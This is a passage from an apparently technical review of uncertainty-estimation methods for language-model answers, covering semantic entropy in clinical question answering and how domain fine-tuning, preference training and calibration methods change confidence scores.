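Semantic entropy performed worse on longer answers. Its AUROC was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.74 to 1) on answers of fewer than 15 characters and 0.73 on those of more than 60. Sixty characters is about ten words, so a "long" answer here could be a single short sentence. The researchers had also left out 98 questions that did not suit a short answer.

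Three specialists then checked 105 questions, on which semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.97. That figure is somewhat suspect because the correctness labels depended partly on how the answers were grouped by meaning. For semantic entropy, the researchers graded an answer from the largest group and counted the question as wrong if two groups tied for largest. A question whose ten answers all had different meanings was therefore automatically counted as wrong. For perplexity, they graded the answer with the lowest perplexity, so the two scores were not evaluated against the same labels.

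Using two selection rules probably mattered little in the full set, where they gave accuracies of 50% and 51%, but the difference was large in the specialists' sample. When a question's sampled answers formed two groups, the specialists accepted 37% of the lowest-perplexity answers and 11% of the answers from the largest group. When all ten sampled answers formed one group, both rules should have selected the same answer, yet the specialists accepted 57% under one rule and 90% under the other. They seem to have judged the two sets of answers by different standards, and the standard for semantic entropy made nearly every question with more than one group count as wrong. The AUROC of 0.76 is therefore the safer estimate.

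The specialists also found that the software had grouped the answers perfectly for only 30% of questions. Perfect grouping is rare even when individual comparisons are accurate. Ten answers can require up to 45 comparisons, and if each were right 97% of the time, all 45 would be right only about a quarter of the time. Semantic entropy can tolerate a misplaced answer or two, because a question whose answers have six meanings still scores higher than one whose answers all mean the same thing. Errors would be harder to tolerate with paragraph-length answers, since each comparison would involve many claims instead of one.

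### Errors that fit a familiar pattern

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues looked for the confident errors that Wu and colleagues had worried about. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), they wrote 100 multiple-choice questions that suggest a familiar answer and then rule it out. In one question, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually raises the suspicion of bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o considered a brain bleed possible even though this patient was born without a brain.

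Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions, while DeepSeek-R1 got 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50% and OpenAI's o1 48%. Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days to encourage variation, and measured how much the answers agreed. Each model's answers agreed with each other much more often than they were right. Smaller models were even more overconfident.

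Newer models would probably do better, and the questions were designed to mislead, so the results do not indicate how common such errors are in ordinary practice. They do show that a model can make a confident mistake without having learned a false fact. GPT-4o had presumably learned that a missing brain cannot bleed, but it followed the usual link between blood thinners and bleeding. Doctors might also most want a second opinion on rare exceptions to common rules. If dorvexatine is safe for most adults but dangerous with one other drug, a model could follow the general rule in every sample.

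Asking newer models for their confidence gives mixed results. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* compared models including OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on medical questions. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third in accuracy and first in calibration. Within the GPT-5 series, larger models were better calibrated. Calibration also varied between specialties, so answers given with 90% confidence may be correct at different rates in cardiology and neurology.

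### Patients' questions, records and reports

Examination questions include every detail needed for the answer, but patients' questions often don't. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?", which leaves out the person's age, illnesses and other medicines. They had a language model rewrite examination questions in this vaguer style, and accuracy fell across models. Sampled answers to a vague question may also differ because each is based on a different assumed patient, and every answer could be right for its patient.

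When a high uncertainty score comes from a vague question, the system should ask the patient to clarify rather than warn about the answer. Liu, Li and their co-authors trained a simple classifier to recognise vague questions from the model's hidden states before it answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5% when the system asked for clarification first. The classifier would not help when the question is clear but the model has learned the wrong answer.

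Irrelevant details can also affect the scores. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) report that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorts both accuracy and uncertainty signals. A threshold that works on average could therefore protect some groups of patients less than others.

Clinical records resemble exam questions even less. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024) raises this objection to the work of Savage and colleagues. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025), Gao, Myers and colleagues argue that the probability of the next word is not the same as pre-test probability, the chance that a patient has a disease before any test results. Testoni and Calixto note that this work covers only a few older models and treats diagnosis as a choice between categories.

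Models may also fail to identify inconclusive records. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested models on hospital notes from the MIMIC database. Without special training, the best model scored 0.057 out of 1 for recognising diagnostic uncertainty, and diagnostic accuracy was only about 0.2. The recognition score measures whether a model recognises that the evidence is insufficient. A model could do this badly and still vary between diagnoses in a way that an uncertainty score could use.

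Radiology reports resemble long answers more closely, since a model that describes a scan makes several claims about it. *UniVRSE* (2025) adapts semantic entropy to medical models that read images, and cites RadFlag, an earlier detector that works without access to the model's internals. A claim can be wrong because the model lacks medical knowledge or because it misread the image. If samples agree because they all describe a typical chest X-ray, their agreement would hide a misreading.

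*WHBench* (2026) graded 22 models' full answers to clinical questions about women's health. The share of answers with an unsafe statement or an unsafe omission ranged from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models nearly always recognised urgent cases, but their success at recognising unsuitable treatments ranged from 18% to 94%. *WHBench* did not test uncertainty scores, though its answers would suit such a test well. Scoring each claim might catch the unsafe statements, but not the omissions.

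### Outside medicine

Tests in the sciences are also split between prose and fixed answers. Bouchard and colleagues tested claims from real prose in FactScore-STEM-Geo, but on encyclopaedia topics rather than questions a chemist would ask at work. Zollicoffer and colleagues used graduate-level science questions with one accepted answer each, and SciFact contains single claims.

Agnimo and colleagues found that rankings of estimators transfer poorly from one task to another, so a law firm, bank or telephone company cannot assume that the medical results apply to its own work. The causes of variation also differ between fields. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give. The answer depends on the country and the lease, so sampled answers may disagree because they apply to different places. If the law changed last year, every sample may repeat the old notice period, and the uncertainty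 score will be low even though the answer is wrong. The same problem occurs with tax thresholds and successive versions of a telecommunications standard. An answer key for these fields has to record the place, date or version for which each answer is correct. Otherwise, outdated answers will be labelled right and current ones wrong.

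## How adapting a model to a domain changes its uncertainty scores

A hospital or law firm can produce a domain-adapted model by training a general model further on texts or questions from its field. This training may correct many mistakes, but it also changes the probabilities that nearly every uncertainty score depends on. An estimator that worked on the general model can therefore behave differently on the adapted one, even for questions that both models answer the same way.

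### Three kinds of training

Continued pretraining works like the model's original training: the model reads texts from the field and learns to predict each next token. Suppose that 70% of texts continue a certain sentence with "daily" and 30% with "weekly". If the model gives "daily" a probability of $p$, its average training loss is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. This training rewards probabilities that match real frequencies. That helps explain why base models, which have had only pretraining, tend to be well calibrated.

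Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of questions and approved answers, usually over several passes, called epochs. Each question normally comes with only one answer, so the loss on each token of that answer is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. This loss is lowest at $p = 1$. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, although the model would usually have picked that token anyway. Training therefore keeps pushing these probabilities towards 1 after the model has learned the answer.

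Preference training, commonly done with direct preference optimization (DPO), shows the model two answers to a question and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more probable. Neither method rewards the model for matching its probabilities to how often each answer is preferred or rewarded. If one answer earns the reward 60% of the time and another earns it 40% of the time, the model earns the most reward by always giving the first. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model usually limits this effect.

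*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration after each stage of this training in Olmo2 7B, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage. On TriviaQA, the calibration error of the average token probability was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the error of stated confidence fell from 0.300 to 0.205, and that of semantic entropy from 0.258 to 0.191. So the growing overconfidence affected token probabilities but not every score. Olmo2's training was general, not medical or legal. Experiments on domain adaptation mostly use supervised fine-tuning, and none of those described below isolates continued pretraining.

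### How training can move a score

The most welcome change is that the model learns new facts. If it learns from a leaflet that the dose of dorvexatine is 4 mg, the estimator has one fewer error to detect.

Training can also lower a model's uncertainty score without correcting its error. For example, a model asked for a dose ten times might answer 40 mg five times, 4 mg three times and 10 mg twice, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.03. After training on questions about other drugs, it answers 40 mg all ten times, and the entropy falls to zero. The model's most common answer is still the same wrong dose, but the score now suggests that the model is sure of it. The entropy would also be zero if training had made all ten answers 4 mg.

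This can happen even if the model has learned nothing about dorvexatine. If training sharpens all its probabilities, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature. At a temperature of 0.2, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, and the chance that all ten samples give 40 mg rises from 0.1% to 43%. A developer could reverse the sharpening by sampling at a higher temperature, but that would not help if the model had learned 40 mg as the dose.

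Training can also change uncertainty scores by changing the style of a model's answers. If it halves their length from 200 tokens to 100, and every token keeps a probability of 0.9, the total negative log probability of an answer falls from 21.1 to 10.5. A threshold of 15 would flag every answer before training and none after it. Learned standard phrases can also raise the average token probability. Suppose 40 tokens about a drug have a geometric mean probability of 0.80, and the model has learned to add 60 tokens of routine advice, each with a probability of 0.999. The mean for the whole answer rises to 0.91, although the probabilities of the tokens about the drug have not changed.

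### Training on facts the model already knows

Medical training sets contain many facts that a good general model has already learned, and these seem to be the main source of overconfidence. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted training questions into known and unknown by asking the model each one several times before training. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on six equal-sized mixtures of multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA, ranging from all unknown to all known.

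When the model was trained on known questions, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps but confidence kept climbing, whereas the two rose together when it was trained on unknown questions. The continued rise in confidence is expected from the loss formula, because once the model gives the right answer, only higher confidence can reduce the loss. Ranking was also worse after training on known questions, with an AUROC of 0.77 at step 600, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown ones. The model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% in both its right and its wrong answers.

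Fine-tuning on a mixture with even one known question for every four unknown ones gave worse calibration than fine-tuning on unknown questions alone. Deleting known questions did not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it on one science test but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and his co-authors also cite earlier work in which teaching a model new facts during fine-tuning triggered hallucinations, so training only on unfamiliar facts carries that risk.

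CogCalib trains the model on all the questions but adds a penalty that restrains its confidence on those it already knows. It classifies a question as known if the model already gives the correct answer a high probability. On OpenBookQA, this cut the calibration error from 11.2% to between 2.5% and 7.3%, depending on the penalty, and accuracy rose slightly. On business questions from MMLU, which were not part of the training, the error fell from 18.4% to between 3.8% and 9.8%. Applying the penalty to every question lowered accuracy because it also slowed the learning of new facts.

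These tests used option letters and short answers. A long training answer about a drug might contain both known and new facts, so CogCalib would have to classify each claim separately to treat it correctly.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares 12 confidence scores before and after supervised fine-tuning. It tests six models, from the small, older BART to Qwen 2.5 14B, on English-to-Afrikaans translation, SQuAD questions and school mathematics. Some scores come from token probabilities, while others measure disagreement between outputs produced with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

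The researchers measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), although they call the result "calibration". Across 216 combinations of model, task and score, PRR fell in 112 (43 of them statistically significant) and rose in 104 (47 significant). PRR also changed during training, by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. The number of training examples made a significant difference in 31 combinations, and in 13 when the number of training steps was the same.

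Some models were not really attempting the task before training, which explains part of the before-and-after difference. When the comparison started after the first epoch instead, PRR fell in 110 combinations, but only two changes were significant.

There is also a problem with the even split between falls and rises. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the changes for average token probability and average token entropy are almost exact opposites. For BART on SQuAD, PRR rises by 0.63 for probability and falls by 0.64 for entropy. High entropy means low confidence, so with the sign of the entropy reversed, both scores should have improved. The researchers seem to have treated high entropy as high confidence. If so, fine-tuning would appear to harm one score whenever it helped the other, and the totals of 112 and 104 would be weak evidence of its real effect.

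Average token probability does not have this problem because its direction is clear. Its PRR rose in 13 of the 18 combinations, including all six on SQuAD, and fell in five, four of them in mathematics. This suggests that fine-tuning helped the ranking more often than it harmed it. The paper's other main finding, that scores based on disagreement become underconfident after training, may also come from a reversed sign.

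The researchers then fine-tuned the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The AUROC of average token probability fell from 0.69 to 0.55 for Qwen 2.5 14B and from 0.53 to 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B, but rose for the other four models. The test used only part of the dataset's 817 questions, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

Confidence was slightly higher on questions that resembled the training questions. A model trained on hundreds of questions about blood-pressure tablets might therefore be confident about dorvexatine because the question looks familiar, even if it has not learned the dose.

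### Biomedical models and a model trained on software manuals

Testoni and Calixto compared ten open models on clinical questions, including two biomedical models. They found that the biomedical models did not give consistently better uncertainty estimates than the general ones, and were not always more accurate. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the biomedical Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B got 71% of questions right and the general Llama 3.1 8B got 65%. Among the larger models, the general Llama 3.1 70B got 83% and the biomedical OpenBioLLM-70B got 76%.

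The comparison cannot isolate the effect of medical training. Judging by their names, both biomedical models come from Llama 3, while the general models of the same sizes come from the later Llama 3.1 and 3.3. The general models' newer base could hide a benefit of medical training or exaggerate a harm. The test also scored only the chosen option, not the explanation.

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment on the prose of an adapted model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on documentation for Lamini, a software library. The dataset had 1,260 questions and answers, and the test questions closely resembled the training questions. GPT-4 graded about 44% of the answers as correct, 38% as correct with extra details and 18% as wrong.

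The model did much worse when it had to use what it had supposedly learned. The researchers ran four tests on 39 names of functions and settings that were new to it. Only the names that passed one test went on to the next.

| Test | Names that passed |
|---|---|
| Describe what the function does | 23 of 39 |
| Name the function, given a description | 9 of 23 |
| Pick it out from similar names | 1 of 9 |
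| Recognise its resemblance to a function on another platform | 0 of 1 |

In the first test, the model described 20 of 23 functions whose names gave away their purpose, such as "add_data", but only 3 of 16 whose names did not. It was apparently guessing from the names. This could be a problem for uncertainty scores, because a misleading name might produce the same wrong guess in every sample. If dorvexatine's name resembled those of drugs with a usual dose of 40 mg, a model could give that dose consistently without having learned it from any text.

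The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers. The extra sentences contain claims that cannot be checked against the reference, so an answer marked "correct with extra details" might still include an error. Porwal and colleagues did not test the model before fine-tuning, so its wordiness and mistakes may not come from the training. They also did not test any uncertainty estimators.

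### Training a model to vary its answers

A different kind of training might make a model's wrong answers vary instead of agree. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, started from the finding that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on SQuAD were identical in all ten samples. To increase variation, they fine-tuned models on several paraphrases of each correct answer instead of one. Their second method used DPO to train the model to prefer a varied list of paraphrases to a repetitive one.

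The table gives the share of correct answers and the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: correct | AUROC | Qwen 2.5 7B: correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 0.778 | 58.8% | 0.732 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.5% | 0.775 | 48.0% | 0.803 |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases | 60.8% | 0.807 | 51.8% | 0.805 |
| DPO for variety | 69.5% | 0.816 | 58.8% | 0.807 |
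| Paraphrases, then DPO | 61.0% | 0.810 | 52.8% | 0.839 |

The clearest evidence comes from DPO for variety. It raised the AUROC for both models while leaving accuracy on TriviaQA almost unchanged, so a change in the number of errors cannot explain the gain. At a threshold that left 80% of correct answers unflagged, semantic entropy also missed fewer hallucinations after fine-tuning on paraphrases. On NQ-Open the share it missed fell from 33.7% to 19.0%, and on SQuAD it was 22.4% instead of 30.3%.

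Training on paraphrases of each answer made wrong answers disagree with one another, even though the paraphrases all state the same fact. This is probably because the training spreads the model's probabilities more widely. A different choice of words still leads to the same answer if the model has learned the fact, but otherwise a different first word can lead to a different fact. Sampling the original models in more varied ways, including at higher temperatures, did not work as well.

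More surprisingly, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy in eight of nine cases, across three models and three question sets, but raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in eight of nine. The training may have introduced errors that varied between samples and were therefore easy to detect. However, three of the AUROC gains were 0.005 or less. The reported accuracies are consistent with 400 questions per test, and with that many questions an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.025.

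A higher AUROC did not always mean a better system. The version of Qwen with the highest AUROC, 0.839, was 6 percentage points less accurate than the original model. A developer who wanted as many correct answers as possible might prefer the DPO version.

Li and colleagues tested only short answers. With paragraphs, training for variety could make the uncertainty scores less reliable, because two answers to the same question would be even less likely to contain the same claims. Such training would probably be more useful with an estimator that scores each claim separately.

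### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Since base models are often better calibrated than adapted ones, a developer can have the adapted model write the answer and use the base model to estimate how probable that answer is. BaseCal runs the finished answer through the base model and averages the probabilities of its tokens. To avoid the computation of running the base model for each answer, another version uses a small trained layer to convert the adapted model's hidden states into approximations of the base model's.

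Tan and colleagues tested both versions on three general chat models. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.031 with the full method and to 0.039 with the version that needs less compute. Across all models and datasets, the full method's error averaged 43% lower than that of the best alternatives that need no marked answers. Results on harder questions were still poor. On SQuAD, the error fell from 0.526 to 0.296, while adjusting the temperature with marked answers reduced it to 0.091.

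Better calibration does not show that the base model is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers report higher accuracy among answers above any confidence threshold. But BaseCal lowers most confidences, so fewer answers pass the threshold, which alone could raise the accuracy of those that do.

Brier scores reflect both calibration and ranking, so they provide some evidence on ranking. On TriviaQA, BaseCal and the adjusted temperature had nearly the same Brier score for Llama, 0.172 and 0.170. On MMLU, their calibration errors were also similar, but BaseCal had a Brier score of 0.147 and the adjusted temperature 0.202. A gap that large suggests that the base model ranked answers better on MMLU.

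An uncertainty score that relies on the base model's probabilities can make an adapted model's correct answers look doubtful. Suppose the adapted model has learned from a new leaflet that the dose of dorvexatine is 4 mg, but the drug was absent from the base model's training data. The base model may give "4" a low probability, and the score would then treat the answer as uncertain because the adapted model had learned something the base model hadn't.

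Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, analyse the same difficulty in multiple-choice questions. They adjust the adapted model's temperature until its confidence matches the base model's. When the two models disagree on a question with two options, the base model gives the adapted model's choice less than 50%, and the closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives both options 50%. Enough of these disagreements push the temperature too high and make the adapted model underconfident.

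DACA therefore sets the temperature using only questions on which the base model and the model being calibrated choose the same option. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, this reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0%. The result is encouraging because it needed no labelled answers. But adaptation has not changed the answers to the questions on which both models agree, so these questions provide little evidence about how much to trust newly learned facts. A single temperature also changes the ranking of answers very little.

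Neither method solves the problems of long answers. BaseCal averages over the tokens, which would hide a single doubtful dose, as other averages do. A base model might also assign low probability to the house style, which would lower the confidence of every answer written in it.

### Training a model to abstain

A model can also learn when not to answer. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, had Llama 3 8B answer each training question ten times. If the semantic entropy of the answers was above a threshold, they trained the model to reply that it didn't know. Otherwise, they trained it to repeat its usual answer. The method needs no reference answers for training, and the fine-tuned model doesn't need to generate ten samples for each question.

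They measure success with a distance that penalises wrong answers and unnecessary refusals. If the model gives $C$ correct and $I$ incorrect answers to $D$ questions, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D-C)^2}{2D^2}}$$

A perfect model has a distance of 0. A model that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right has a distance of 0.30. If it learns to refuse 20 of the 30 questions it got wrong, but also refuses 10 of the 70 it got right, the distance falls only to 0.29.

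On one-sentence answers to new questions from the training datasets, abstention training lowered the distance from 0.380 to 0.364 when Llama 3 70B grouped the samples by meaning. When DeBERTa grouped them, the distance rose to 0.411, so grouping errors were enough to make the model worse than it was before training. On datasets not used in training, the distance fell from 0.425 to 0.406 with Llama 3 70B's grouping.

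The method could also reinforce misconceptions. If the model wrongly answers 40 mg in all ten samples, the entropy is zero, and the training teaches it to repeat that answer. Semantic entropy would probably score worse in a later test on this model, because the model would refuse many of the questions on which its answers vary. Refusing also withholds the whole of a long answer when only the dose is doubtful.

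### Training a model to state its confidence

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to give a confidence with each answer. They sampled several answers to every training question and measured the share that matched the most common one. They then trained the models to state the actual accuracy of answers with that level of agreement, rather than the share itself, because a model's answers agree more often than they are correct. If only 70% of unanimous answers were correct, the model would learn to state about 70% for them.

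The researchers trained the models on questions about academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia, then tested them on medical and legal questions and on TruthfulQA. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 mini. "Joint training" added a second task, in which the model picked which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

| | Before | Confidence training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
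| Medical questions: AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Medical questions: calibration error | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Legal questions: AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Legal questions: calibration error | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA: AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA: calibration error | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The training transferred to both professional fields, though the AUROC of 0.66 on legal questions is still low. On TruthfulQA, ranking improved but calibration got worse, so a developer cannot infer one from the other. Another experiment by Steyvers and colleagues showed this too. When they trained the model to state its raw level of agreement, its AUROC was about the same, but its calibration error was 0.27 higher on average.

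Accuracy hardly changed, so these gains came from better confidence statements rather than an easier set of errors. However, the training targets depended on agreement between samples, so a misconception the model always repeats would get the same target as a fact it always gets right. The tests used short answers, numbers and multiple-choice options. A model that learned to state one percentage per answer would still give a patient only one percentage for an answer containing eight claims about dorvexatine.

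### Does adaptation harm uncertainty estimates?

The claim is best supported for the calibration of token probabilities. Wang and colleagues found overconfidence after training on known facts, and BaseCal and DACA both start from the well-documented overconfidence of chat models. The evidence on ranking is mixed. Training on known facts gave a lower AUROC than training on unknown ones, but ordinary fine-tuning often improved semantic entropy in Li and colleagues' experiments. Training aimed at the scores themselves improved ranking in several cases.

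A change in AUROC also combines two effects, since training changes both the model's errors and the estimator's ability to detect them. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The estimator flags the 25 errors that vary between samples but misses the 15 that are the same every time. It flags no correct answers. Domain training corrects 20 of the varying errors and makes the other five the same every time. The middle column shows what would have happened if those five had still varied.

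| | Before training | After, if five errors still varied | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Errors flagged | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Errors not flagged | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 20% | 16% | 20% |

The fall from 0.81 to 0.63 is beneficial because it comes entirely from corrected errors. The further fall to 0.50 is harmful because five wrong answers are no longer flagged. Someone who trusts only unflagged answers faces the same 20% error rate as before training, but now gets an answer to every question instead of only 75.

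None of these studies compares a model's uncertainty scores on answers of several sentences before and after domain training. The training could affect these scores differently from scores on short answers. If a general model includes each of eight claims 90% of the time, only about 20% of pairs of its answers contain the same claims. If domain training teaches the model a house style that raises the rate for each claim to 99%, the share of matching pairs rises to 85%. Disagreement about a dose would then be much easier to see, unless the training had also made the model give the same wrong dose every time.

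To find out how domain training changes its model's uncertainty scores, a hospital could have the original and adapted versions of its model answer the same patient questions several times and ask pharmacists to check the claims. For each error by the original model, it would need to record whether training corrected the error, left it detectable or made the model repeat it consistently, and to count any new errors. The hospital could also use these answers to check whether a threshold chosen for the original model still flags a reasonable share of claims.
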